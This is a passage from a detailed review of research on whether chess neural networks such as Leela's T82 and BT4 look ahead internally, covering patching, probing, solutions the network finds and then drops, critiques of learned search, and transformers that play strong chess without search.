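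The evidence is weaker for puzzles in which the first two plies end on different squares, where the patching effects were smaller and the single weight in the layer-12 head mattered less than all the others together. That head may be specialized for sacrifices, which the puzzle selection made unusually common. The results don't depend on which of the network's outputs one measures. The conference version of the paper repeats the interventions using T82's estimate of its chance of winning and finds similar results.

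Sandmann and colleagues reran these tests on the original T82, with its record of past positions, and got similar results for 23,601 solved puzzles. Their probe reached 90%. The extra training by Jenner and colleagues therefore did not create the lookahead.

### The order of events across the layers

Jenner and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 14, so layer 12 is the thirteenth. Their results suggest that the network first detects the detail that determines the puzzle's solution, then computes the future move on the square where it will happen, and then transfers the result to the square of the present move.

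Sandmann and colleagues also measured how good the network's choice is at each layer. They took the activations after a given layer, switched off everything later layers would add, and applied the usual output stage. They then had the resulting players compete in a tournament. The table gives the players' Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%.

| After layer | Elo | What the patches and probes show at roughly this depth |
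|---|---|---|
| Input only | 351 | – |
| 0 to 5 | 609 to 993 | The altered square matters most |
| 6 to 11 | 997 to 1,117 | The landing square of the third ply becomes important |
| 12 | 1,356 | A head carries information to the landing square of the first ply, and the probe is most accurate |
| 13 | 1,670 | The landing square of the first ply dominates |
| 14 (full network) | 2,268 | – |

Sixty percent of the gain from input to output comes in the last three layers, when the result of the lookahead reaches the square of the current move. This timing doesn't prove that lookahead causes the gain. Training never required the earlier layers to be compatible with the output stage, so they may hold useful results that the output stage can't yet use.

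In one puzzle that Sandmann and colleagues print in full, the top-ranked move changes several times across the layers. In the solution, Black sacrifices a knight on g3, White takes it with a pawn, and Black's rook mates on h6. The output stage ranks the knight sacrifice first after layers 6 to 8, a losing queen check first after layers 9 and 10, and the sacrifice first again after layer 11. After layer 12, the rook move to h6 leads with 52%, but the sacrifice returns to first place after layer 13 and ends at 88%. Sandmann and colleagues describe the rook move as a positional idea that may pin a pawn. But it is also the mating move two plies later, so the output stage may be reading a stored future move as a candidate for the present one, though a single puzzle isn't enough to establish this.

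T82 thus uses thirteen of its fifteen layers before the result of a three-ply line reaches the place where it can affect the choice of move. This doesn't show that a network needs thirteen layers. The connections alone could take as few as three attention steps in the knight puzzle, linking the rook to h4, h4 to the enemy king, and h4 back to g6. Three layers are also enough to look two steps ahead in the graph problems of Ma and Sojoudi. A chess network has more to do, because it must also work out which replies are forced and compare the line with other moves. Still, training doesn't reward finishing early, and the heads that follow piece movements are spread fairly evenly through the layers. A shallower network trained from scratch might fit the same computation into fewer layers. Cutting T82 off after layer 7 can't show whether it would, because T82's first eight layers learned to rely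 on the seven that follow.

### The small network's failures

Little Demon 2 has about 280 times fewer parameters than T82, and it fails all 22,500 puzzles. Jenner and colleagues chose the puzzles because Little Demon 2 fails them, so these failures don't show that lookahead requires a larger network. Any puzzles it solved by looking ahead would be among the 877,500 they discarded. Little Demon 2 did solve many of the discarded puzzles, whose solutions are also at least three plies long, but it is unknown whether it used lookahead or heuristics.

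The failures are also poor evidence that lookahead is missing. The condition covers all of the player's moves, including the last. In the knight puzzle, Little Demon 2 therefore gives the rook move at most 10% even when the knight and pawn are already gone and the rook can mate at once. A network that misses a mate in one move evaluates the current position badly. It would fail such a puzzle even if it represented the right line, because it wouldn't evaluate that line as winning.

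Jenner and colleagues did not run their patches or probes on Little Demon 2, and no other published study appears to have done so. Whether it lacks lookahead is therefore untested. Running the same patches on the same puzzles wouldn't help much. The altered positions lower T82's probability for the winning move from at least 50% to below 10%, a drop of at least 2.2 in log odds, compared with at most 0.2 in Little Demon 2. Patching a square transfers part of the difference between the runs on the original and altered positions, so whatever the small network computes, patching can transfer almost nothing.

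Results from Sokoban are a reason not to read too much into such failures. The medium levels are ones that a DRC(1,1) without memory failed to solve, yet a DRC(1,1) with memory turned out to hold short plans.

None of this undermines the finding about T82. The small network was an imperfect stand-in for simple heuristics, because a network 280 times as large can also learn much better heuristics. The evidence for lookahead in T82 therefore comes from the patches, heads and probes, which concern particular future moves, and not from the difficulty of the puzzles.

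### Other Leela networks

Published tests have measured the strength of several other networks from the project without search. The table combines results from Monroe and colleagues with Sandmann and colleagues' results for T82. Each network plays its most probable move on the same 10,000 Lichess puzzles.

| Network | Parameters | Depth | Puzzles solved | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 192 numbers per square | 2.5 million | 8 layers | 61.5% | – |
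| Small transformer, 256 numbers per square | 4.0 million | 8 layers | 64.2% | – |
| T82 | 95 to 109 million | 15 layers | 88.6% | 2,268 |
| Leela-CF, a newer transformer | 191 million | 15 layers | 93.5% | 2,374 |
| Leela-CNN, convolutional | 195 million | 40 blocks | 82.1% | 2,096 |

(The Elo figures come from two tournaments with similar reference points, so small differences mean little. The two small transformers played in a separate tournament.)

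Only the two small transformers allow a controlled comparison of size. They have the same depth and training, and the wider one, with 60% more parameters, solved 2.7 percentage points more puzzles and was 87 Elo points stronger. Monroe and colleagues gained about as much from a design change at nearly the same size. A better way of giving the attention heads information about how squares relate to each other added 3.2 percentage points and 83 Elo over the simplest method. Leela-CF is deeper and wider than the small transformers and was trained for longer, so comparing them can't show which difference accounts for its improvement.

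Leela-CNN shows that neither the number of parameters nor the number of serial steps predicts strength across different designs. Its size implies two convolutions per block, so it applies about 80 in sequence, compared with 30 steps in T82. It also has about twice as many parameters as T82, but it solves fewer puzzles, probably because each convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares. The training may also have differed.

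Solving puzzles isn't a measure of lookahead, and Monroe and colleagues did not test whether any of their networks represent later moves. They say planning needs deeper analysis.

Follow-up work on the internals of Leela's networks has mostly used networks of the same depth. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used the same network as Jenner and colleagues. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) is about BT4, a stronger network that represents each square with 1,024 numbers but also has 15 layers.

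Sandmann and colleagues also applied their layer-by-layer readout to four other Leela networks, which have 10 or 15 layers and represent each square with 256 to 768 numbers. In all four, some intermediate layers picked correct first moves that the final output rejected, so even networks with only 10 layers reach some solutions before their last layer. But the readout covers only the current move, which a heuristic could supply without lookahead. Sandmann and colleagues ran the patches and probes only on T82.

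The 10-layer networks would be the easiest to compare with T82, because the readout already works on them and the patches could probably carry over with few changes. Researchers would have to select the puzzles without using any of the networks in the comparison. They could use Lichess's difficulty ratings, which are based on human attempts. Jenner and colleagues rejected these ratings because people and networks find different things hard, but that drawback may be worth accepting when comparing networks. A conventional chess engine could choose the altered positions, and each network would need its own copy with random weights as a baseline for the probes.

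Even then, a negative result would be hard to interpret. The probes and patches test for the correct line, so they work best on puzzles that both networks solve. Those will tend to be the easier puzzles, where the 10-layer network might have learned the pattern well enough to do without lookahead.

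## How far a chess network of fixed depth looks ahead, and whether it acts on it

T82 runs the same 15 layers on an obvious recapture as on a difficult sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues applied their layer-by-layer readout to 10,000 positions from computer games. In about one position in twenty, an early layer already assigned a probability of at least 60% to the move that the full network finally chose, so the later layers added little to the choice. T82 can't use that computation on a harder position instead, and because it has no memory, it can't gain computing time by waiting, as the DRC agents do.

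The number of plies that fit into 15 layers is hard to predict. In T82, the result of a three-ply line reaches the square of the present move only in the thirteenth layer, which seems to leave no room for longer lines. But a network that worked out one ply per layer could reach 15 plies, and Ma and Sojoudi's construction for graphs, which roughly doubles the distance with each layer, would reach 4,097 steps. Following many lines at once is harder. A chess position typically has 30 to 40 legal moves. With 35 at every turn, there are 42,875 lines of three plies and about 64 billion of seven. After each layer, T82 holds 768 numbers for each of 64 squares, or 49,152 in total. It can't store even one number for each seven-ply line, so it could look that far only along a small selection of them.

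### Lines of five and seven plies

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz applied the patches and probes of Jenner and colleagues to later plies. The study uses their 22,000 puzzles for lines of three and five plies, and another 2,200 puzzles for lines of seven. (It calls each ply a move, so "seven moves ahead" means four moves by the player and three by the opponent.)

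Cruz sorted the puzzles by where the pieces land. In a puzzle labelled 11234, the first two plies land on the same square and each later ply lands on a new one. Patching the landing square of the fifth ply had a strong effect on the choice of first move in 11223 puzzles, a moderate effect in 11234 puzzles and almost none in 11233 puzzles. The third ply shows a similar order, which led Cruz to propose a rule about any three consecutive plies that begin and end with the player:

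| Landing squares | What happens | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Strongest |
| A, B, C | All three plies land on different squares | Moderate |
| A, C, C | The player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | Weakest |

The rule fits the third and fifth plies well and the seventh only roughly. For the seventh ply, patching had a small effect in most types of puzzle. Probes became less accurate for later plies, and at the seventh they did only slightly better than probes on a network with random weights. Cruz concludes that seven plies is near the network's limit. The evidence for five plies is much stronger, though it also depends on the type of position.

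Even a clear effect at the seventh ply wouldn't prove that the network had worked through the line move by move. The last square may hold a piece that the player will eventually capture, and a network that recognized the whole attack as one pattern would also need information about that square. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

T82 doesn't seem to need more layers to transfer results in longer lines. The attention head in layer 12 that carries information from the landing square of the third ply to that of the first also carries it there directly from the fifth ply and, to a small extent, from the seventh. Working backwards one turn at a time would instead take three attention steps in different layers, from the seventh ply to the fifth, then to the third, then to the first. In some puzzles the head does connect the fifth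 ply to the third, but it runs only once per move, so a later layer would have to carry the information on to the first. T82 must still work out the distant plies before layer 12, and probably does so alongside the nearer ones.

Probes could also decode the opponent's plies, although patching their squares had little direct effect. They decoded the opponent's fourth ply less accurately than the player's fifth. This is some evidence against the network working forwards one ply at a time, since it would then need the fourth ply before the fifth, but the network may just store the opponent's plies in a form that the probe decodes less well.

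The head just described matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in other lines, mainly longer ones. How far T82 looks ahead in a given position may therefore depend on whether training produced a suitable connection for that position, as well as on the number of layers.

### Two lines at once

To find out whether T82 also looks ahead along a second line, Cruz searched about 4 million Lichess puzzles for positions in which the network gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. After either move, it had to give both the reply and the player's next move a probability of at least 70%. One of the two lines had to be the correct solution, neither could be a quick checkmate, and their first and third plies had to land on four different squares. Only 609 puzzles met all the conditions.

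In puzzles with two lines, patching the landing square of one line's third ply often raised the odds of the other line's first move. In the knight sacrifice, this would be like disrupting the rook's mating square and finding that the network now ranks a quiet alternative first. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line, and the published results cover four groups of only 36 to 111 puzzles each. The head in layer 12 seemed to carry information backwards within each line separately.

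This is the best evidence that T82 looks ahead along more than one line, but it isn't clear evidence of search. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%, so lowering the score of one first move automatically makes the others more likely. The result therefore requires only that the later moves in each line affect the score of that line's first move. The experiment doesn't show whether those scores reflect how well each line turns out or how familiar each attack looks. In the first case, the network performs a very small search, with the output stage comparing the lines, while in the second it is comparing two patterns.

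### Tracing the computation in BT4

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced the computation of BT4, which is wider than T82 but has the same number of layers. They did not decide beforehand which future moves to look for. They trained a sparse approximation of every attention and feedforward step. For a feedforward step with input x, the approximation is

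z = Top-30(W_E x + b_E),  ŷ = W_D z + b_D,

where z has 16,384 entries, called features, and Top-30 sets all but the 30 largest to zero. Because so few are active on each square, people can often tell what a feature responds to, such as an opposing knight or a square that the player's bishop can reach. A similar approximation replaces each attention step with features that also show which square the information came from. The approximations are imperfect. For some steps they account for only a little over 60% of the variation in the original output.

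To find out what a feature does, Lin and colleagues changed the network's activations h to

h′ = h + α · a · w,

where a is the feature's activity and w its direction in the network. With α = −1, this removes the feature's contribution. The rest of the original network then runs as usual, and the researchers measure how the probability of a move changes. They keep the features with the largest effects and link those that affect one another.

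One example is the knight sacrifice on g6 followed by the rook's mate on h4. Features for a rook attack were active on h4 while BT4 was choosing the knight move, and later features carried this information to g6. Jenner and colleagues had found the same route in T82 with different methods, which suggests that it isn't peculiar to one network. However, this is a single worked example, not a measurement over many puzzles.

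Lin and colleagues also listed the 100 most influential features for each of BT4's two most likely moves in many positions. On average, 7% of the features on either list were on both, and less than 2% were when the network was confident. BT4 therefore appears to work on several candidate moves in parallel. Part of this separation arises because the output stage scores each move from its own start and end squares.

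### Mates in one to five moves

Lin and colleagues tested BT4 without tree search on Lichess puzzles that end in checkmate, using 20,000 puzzles for each length up to four moves and 5,000 for mates in five. They don't say whether solving a puzzle required the whole line or only the correct first move. The last column estimates how often BT4 got the first move right if the whole line was required. Each estimate is the accuracy in that row divided by the accuracy in the row above, assuming that a mate in five becomes a typical mate in four after the first move and reply.

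| Puzzle | Plies to mate | Accuracy | Estimated first-move accuracy if the whole line counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate in 1 | 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Mate in 2 | 3 | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| Mate in 3 | 5 | 89.0% | 91.8% |
| Mate in 4 | 7 | 77.6% | 87.2% |
| Mate in 5 | 9 | 70.7% | 91.1% |

This table is a poor measure of how far BT4 looks ahead. A network whose lookahead stopped at five plies should do worse on longer mates, and BT4's accuracy does fall as mates get longer. But it falls gradually, with no sudden drop at any length, and the estimate for mates in five is slightly higher than for mates in four. If a puzzle counts as solved only when the whole line is correct, much of the fall comes from having to choose more moves correctly.

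A network relying on heuristics would also do worse on longer mates. Long mates are rarer in games, so the network has had fewer chances to learn their patterns, and their first moves may be less obvious. The 70.7% on mates in five doesn't show that the network looks ahead nine plies. It may find the first check with a strong heuristic, then run all 15 layers again on a position that is two plies closer to mate.

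Results from a single network can't separate the effect of depth from the difficulty of the puzzles, so a comparison with one of Leela's 10-layer networks would help here too. If it matched BT4 on mates in two but fell sharply behind on mates in four, the difference in the number of layers would be a plausible cause, provided the two networks were trained similarly and judged ordinary positions about equally well.

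BT4 also fails for reasons unrelated to how far ahead it looks. In one position that Lin and colleagues examined, White can checkmate by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8%. When the researchers removed one early feature, which detects White's own pawn on g2, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6%. They traced the error to BT4 giving too much weight to defence. Correcting it required no extra lookahead, since the mate was one ply away and already a leading candidate.

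### Solutions that T82 finds and then drops

Sandmann and colleagues found similar failures in T82. They call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move ranks first after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They selected difficult puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues did, again requiring T82 to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. This ensured that T82 could find the rest of the line. The selection produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that T82 solved.

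These numbers come from a set of difficult puzzles and don't show how common the problem is in general. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, T82 fails about 1,140. The rates Sandmann and colleagues report for later experiments on this broader set imply that roughly 450 of those failures are forgotten puzzles.

An intermediate layer could find the right move by luck, because there are 15 readouts before the final one and the earlier layers favour aggressive moves. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, those that an intermediate layer solves but the final layer gets wrong, the correct first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patches and probes to test whether lookahead was involved.

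| Measurement | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy of a probe for the third ply | 90% | 79% |
| Median probability of the correct move after layer 13 | 46.9% | 26.2% |
| Median probability of the correct move in the final output | 79.5% | 15.9% |
| Estimated chance of winning, before the first move | 63.0% | 21.6% |
| Estimated chance of winning, after the correct first move | 88.6% | 75.6% |

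In 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles that could be tested, patching the landing square of the third ply had a larger effect than 95% of patches on random squares. The next test used 2,068 puzzles that met this criterion and in which the correct move still led after layer 13. Cutting the single connection from the third ply to the first in a layer-12 attention head removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, while cutting all the head's other connections did so in 9.8%. Cutting the corresponding connection in a layer-13 head as well raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%. These are lower bounds, because information about the third ply can take other routes. They show that lookahead supported the correct move in a substantial share of forgotten puzzles, though not in all.

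In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after T82's last attention step. The feedforward step that follows, the last of the network's 30 serial steps, then displaces it. In 68.3% of forgotten puzzles, the replacement is a quiet move, neither a check nor a capture.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward safe moves. They measured each layer's preferences with scoring terms from an older version of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and found that the late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Favouring such moves is sensible in most games, and the last layer makes T82 much stronger overall, but the winning move in these puzzles is usually a sacrifice.

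To test the explanation, the researchers computed the direction in the activations that makes T82 give more weight to the opponent's threats, then shifted the activations after layer 13 the opposite way. T82 then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the broader set, its solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it failed 129 puzzles that it had previously solved. Shifting the activations in random directions helped much less.

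This result is weaker evidence than it first appears. With the same change, T82 also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change does more than uncover solutions the network already had. It makes T82 more aggressive, and aggressive moves are usually right in puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether their directions merely encode a preference for checks, captures and sacrifices, and found that this preference explains only part of the effect. When they made T82 more aggressive as early as layer 2, about three quarters of the improvement in the forgotten puzzles it recovered still appeared in the final layer. This suggests that the change mainly weakened the last layer's suppression of a move that earlier layers had already found.

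The training objective doesn't favour the quiet moves. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training on these positions would have pushed T82 towards the solution. These positions probably never occurred in training, and T82 applied a preference it had learned from more ordinary ones.

Lookahead can therefore affect a network's calculation without determining its move. In forgotten puzzles, the network represents the future moves, and they raise the probability of the right first move, but another influence outweighs them. A solve rate measures only whether the network ends up choosing the right move. About a fifth of the forgotten puzzles are mates in two, which are three plies long and well within the distance T82 can handle. Its failures on them are not evidence of a shortage of layers,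 and some of BT4's failures on longer mates may also occur because another influence outweighs the future moves.

### The case against search

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by the pseudonymous p.b. (2024), is the strongest published criticism of the lookahead findings. It argues that all the evidence from patching and probing is consistent with a network that has learned multi-move patterns. One such pattern might include the condition that a rook can reach h4 in two plies. The network would then represent h4, and disrupting that representation would change its move, even though it never worked out the consequences of any move. A search algorithm should also work in unusual positions, whereas a network that relies on stored patterns would need many examples of each kind.

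To test this, p.b. used chess problems by human composers, which look unlike ordinary games and are meant to be hard to guess. p.b. started with 193,704 problems from the website of a German problem-chess association and kept 1,895 that followed the normal rules and had exactly one winning move. Of these, 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves. The Leela network chose the correct first move in slightly more than half.

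The main test uses the network's estimated chance of winning, which should be high if the network chose a move because it had calculated the mate. Yet the estimate averaged about 40% for the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% for those it failed. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to zero even in problems that the network solved. The network also solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, while a player who calculates would be expected to do the opposite. The post attributes this to short problems having more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer moves in which to be original.

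p.b. accepts that these results don't exclude a mixture in which lookahead occasionally contributes, but considers it ruled out that deliberate calculation accounts for a substantial part of Leela's skill.

A member of Jenner's team replied in the comments that these problems were probably too hard. Leela might often find the first move because it looks natural, without calculating why it wins, so the low estimates would reflect lucky guesses. The team had used Little Demon 2 as a filter partly to exclude such cases. p.b. had considered a similar filter but expected the opposite complaint, that it selects puzzles transformers are bad at.

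The later figures from Sandmann and colleagues are effectively a version of this test on filtered puzzles from real games. The estimated chance of winning was 63.0% in solved puzzles and 21.6% in forgotten ones, a gap of about 41 percentage points rather than 10. This fits the reply, but the two groups of puzzles may also differ in other ways, such as material.

The forgotten puzzles also show a weakness in the test, because a low estimated chance of winning is poor evidence that lookahead is missing. Patching showed that the future moves affected T82's output in most of these puzzles, yet its estimated chance of winning was only 21.6%. Sandmann and colleagues found that this estimate is close to an average over the moves T82 might play, weighted by their probabilities. If T82 gives the winning move a probability of 16% and most of the rest goes to moves that draw or lose, its estimate will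 be low even if it has looked ahead along the winning line.

The results by mate length are also inconclusive. Longer composed mates were easier for Leela, but longer Lichess mates were harder for BT4. Differences between the networks may explain this, but the more likely reason is that the two collections differ in how natural the first moves look. If so, accuracy by length depends heavily on who made the puzzles and why.

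The two sides disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. p.b. argues that Leela doesn't search, in the sense of deliberately going through possible outcomes, while Jenner and colleagues claim only that it looks ahead along one line in certain positions. The member of their team thought it quite plausible that lookahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. As a further experiment, p.b. proposed retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both players cooperate to reach checkmate. If Leela has a general procedure for looking ahead, it should learn these quickly, while patterns for beating a resisting opponent should be of little use. The member of Jenner's team expected Leela to learn them faster than a new network would, but mostly because of something closer to pattern recognition, so the two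 sides would still explain a fast result differently.

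## Strong chess transformers that play without search

Researchers have looked for future moves inside only a few chess networks, but playing strength offers a quicker way to argue that a network looks ahead. Good chess seems to require considering future moves, so a network that plays well without search would have to do something similar inside its layers. Several networks are now strong enough to test this argument, and they also show how strength depends on size, depth and training data.

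### Learning from a search engine's evaluations

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to reproduce the evaluations of Stockfish 16, a conventional engine that searches. They collected 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds each, which would have taken a single copy 24 years. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, has about 530 million positions and 15.3 billion evaluated moves.

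Stockfish gives its scores c in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted these into a chance of winning:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

A lead of one pawn corresponds to a 59% chance of winning, and a lead of three to 75%. The scale was divided into 128 equal ranges, and networks were trained to predict the right one. Networks were also trained on a simpler target, Stockfish's preferred move. The table compares three versions of a network with 9 million parameters, trained on a million games.

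| Training target | Input | How it chooses a move | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | A position and one legal move | One pass per legal move, then the highest value | 83.3% |
| State value | A position | One pass per position it could move to, then the worst one for the opponent | 77.5% |
| Behavioural cloning | A position | One pass, then the most probable move | 65.7% |

Only behavioural cloning produces a policy network. The state-value method is a one-ply search, because ordinary chess code makes each move before the network evaluates the resulting position. Ruoss and colleagues used action values for their main networks. With this method, the code lists the legal moves, but the network has to compute the effect of each one.

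The action-value method takes one pass per legal move, or about 30 in a typical position. These passes don't depend on one another, so they add no serial steps. A 16-layer network still has only 16 layers to evaluate a move, but it can use all of them for that move, while Leela's policy networks have to handle every candidate in the same pass.

Much of the advantage of action values comes from having more data, since each position supplies about 30 labels instead of one. When all three versions trained on 40 million examples, the two value methods were about equally strong, but behavioural cloning was still some 250 Elo points weaker. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that its labels contain too little information, because they give the best move but not how good the others are.

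### Three sizes

The main networks trained on all 10 million games.

| Player | Layers | Numbers per token | Tournament Elo | Lichess rating against bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 8 | 256 | 2025 | 2054 | 88.9% |
| 136 million | 8 | 1,024 | 2259 | 2156 | 94.5% |
| 270 million | 16 | 1,024 | 2299 | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | – | – | 2711 | 2713 | 99.8% |

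The 136-million-parameter network is four times as wide as the smallest one, and the 270-million-parameter network is twice as deep as the 136-million one. In the tournament, the extra width added 234 Elo points and the extra depth added 40. Widening the network also added far more parameters, so a fairer comparison is the gain per doubling of parameters, which is about 60 points for width and 40 for depth. The smaller gain from depth may reflect diminishing returns as the networks grew, but depth had no obvious advantage. In the ratings against bots, depth added more than width (143 points compared with 102), but those ratings are based on only 169 to 553 games per network.

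The largest network remained 412 Elo points behind Stockfish, the engine that labelled its data, which gives it an expected score of about 8.5% against Stockfish. Of the 10,000 puzzles, the network failed 460 and Stockfish failed 20. Labels based on a longer search did not help a 9-million-parameter network, which solved 84.0% of a smaller puzzle set when Stockfish had 50 milliseconds per move for labelling and 83.3% when it had 500. At that size, the network rather than the quality of the labels seems to limit performance.

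The largest network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 over 174 games against humans. Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level, although its rating against bots was about 600 points lower. To explain the gap, they suggest that humans resign in lost positions where bots keep playing, that the two groups' ratings aren't comparable, and that bots punish tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. They point out that online ratings are well above ratings from games at a physical board, and that nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls.

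Larger networks also need enough data. When Ruoss and colleagues trained on only 10,000 games, networks with 7 million parameters or more overfitted, doing worse on new positions as they fitted the training set more closely. With 100,000 or a million games the overfitting disappeared, and larger networks generally solved more puzzles.

### Depth at a fixed size

Ruoss and colleagues also varied depth while holding the number of parameters constant, by making the layers of deeper networks narrower. They trained these networks on a million games and tested them on 1,000 puzzles.

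| Layers | Puzzles solved | Positions where it chose Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

The study concludes that performance increases with depth up to about 16 layers, but its results support a weaker claim. With 1,000 puzzles, each score near 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers are indistinguishable on puzzles. Scores for an 8-layer network with what appear to be the same settings also ranged from 79.5% to 84.0% across the study, a wider spread than the gap between 8 and 16 layers.

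The four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one, more likely because it trained poorly than because of a limit on what four layers can compute. Using the same learning rate for all the networks may have caused this. If poor training was the problem, it also explains part of the improvement from four layers to eight. It is fairly safe to say that two layers are too few at this size and that using more than eight helps little.

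Ruoss and colleagues tested depth because a transformer might carry out one step of an iterative computation, such as a search, in each layer. If so, extra layers should help most on puzzles with long solutions. They report only averages over all puzzles, which could hide this effect.

### Teaching a network the geometry of the board

The networks of Ruoss and colleagues read a position as a line of 77 characters and have to learn from examples that the corners a1 and h8 lie on the same diagonal. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, used one token per square, as in T82, and gave every attention head information about how each pair of squares is related. In their networks, called Chessformers, the attention score between squares i and j is

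e_ij = (q_i + a_ij) · (k_j + b_ij) / √d,

where q_i and k_j come from the activations as in T82, and a_ij and b_ij are further lists of d numbers, learned separately for each pair of squares. Multiplying out the brackets shows what this adds. The term a_ij · b_ij can connect two squares a knight's move apart whatever stands on them, while q_i · b_ij can do so only when there is a knight on square i.

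The test used an 8-layer network with 6 million parameters, trained on games in which Leela had used tree search. With the better encoding, the network predicted the search's preferred move 59.27% of the time, compared with 57.44% when it had only a learned label for each square. Doubling the number of parameters at this size adds about 1.5 percentage points, so the better encoding improved accuracy slightly more than doubling the network would.

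In the 2026 version of the architecture, this information also depends on the whole position, as it does in T82. Monroe and colleagues found that a network of 2.5 million parameters with this encoding played as well as one of 3.7 million with simple labels, while using about 60% as much computation. Both networks had eight layers, so the encoding made up for the smaller network's narrower layers without adding serial steps.

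Monroe and Chalmers compared their networks with those of Ruoss and colleagues, taking the latter's Elo figures from an earlier version of that study. Those figures differ slightly from the ones above.

| Network | Layers | Passes per move | Elo | Puzzles solved | Billion operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-6M | 8 | 1 | 2105 | 65.3% | 0.2 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 9 million | 8 | 20 | 2007 | 85.5% | 14.2 |
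| CF-240M | 15 | 1 | 2347 | 93.5% | 12.8 |
| CF-240M, evaluating every legal move | 15 | 20 | 2385 | 97.6% | 256 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million | 16 | 20 | 2299 | 93.5% | 427 |

(Monroe and Chalmers assume 20 legal moves per position.)

CF-240M matches the 270-million-parameter network on puzzles and is somewhat stronger in games, with about a thirtieth of the computation. Most of the saving comes from running one pass instead of twenty. A single pass of the older network takes about 21 billion operations, only 1.7 times as many as a pass of CF-240M.

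It is more surprising that one pass is enough, since behavioural cloning did so poorly for Ruoss and colleagues. The encoding probably helps, and the training labels may too, because the visit shares from Leela's search indicate which alternatives were nearly as good. Ruoss and colleagues had predicted that labels covering all the moves would largely close the gap.

The strongest published Chessformer, Leela-CF, scores 2374 with one pass and 2466 when it evaluates every legal move. The higher score is still about 250 points below Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move. According to Lc0 (2024), the Leela project's BT4 network, using one pass per move, solved more puzzles rated 2200 to 2800 than DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network did by evaluating every legal move.

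Leela Chess Zero's developers once changed network depth while keeping size nearly constant. They report that BT2, with 15 layers and 82 million parameters, was 110 Elo points stronger without search than BT1, which had 12 wider layers and 92 million parameters. But BT2 was also the first to use attention that adapts to the whole position. The developers estimate that this alone makes a network play as if it were 50% larger, so the three extra layers may have contributed little. No later chess study appears to have repeated Ruoss and colleagues' depth experiment with size held fixed.

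### Running the layers more than once

A chess network can also gain serial steps by running its layers repeatedly. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* with DiffuSearch, an eight-layer transformer with 7 million parameters. DiffuSearch fills in blanks for its next move, the following three plies and the positions between them. In each of 20 rounds, it predicts every blank, keeps the highest-confidence predictions and clears the rest. Its choice of move can therefore depend on later moves and positions it has already predicted. Over the 20 rounds, it makes 160 layer applications in sequence.

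After training on 100,000 games, DiffuSearch reached 1995 Elo and solved 58.5% of puzzles. A transformer of the same design that chose its move in one pass reached 1467 Elo and solved 20.8%, and adding a tree search with 100 simulations per move did not improve it. A plain transformer stopped improving with added depth after two to four layers, whereas DiffuSearch kept improving up to 16.

Extra information in the training data explains only part of DiffuSearch's advantage over the one-pass transformer. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 games, the one-pass transformer chose Stockfish's move 22.1% of the time. An ordinary transformer trained to write out its move followed by the same future moves and positions that DiffuSearch predicts reached 27.4%, while DiffuSearch reached 41.3%. When Ye and colleagues had DiffuSearch predict only the moves, without the positions between them, its accuracy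 fell to 15.1%. It seems to need the board after each move to make use of the next move.

DiffuSearch shows that a small network can learn to use its own predictions of future play, but it was trained to make those predictions. It therefore provides little evidence about whether lookahead emerges in networks trained only to choose moves.

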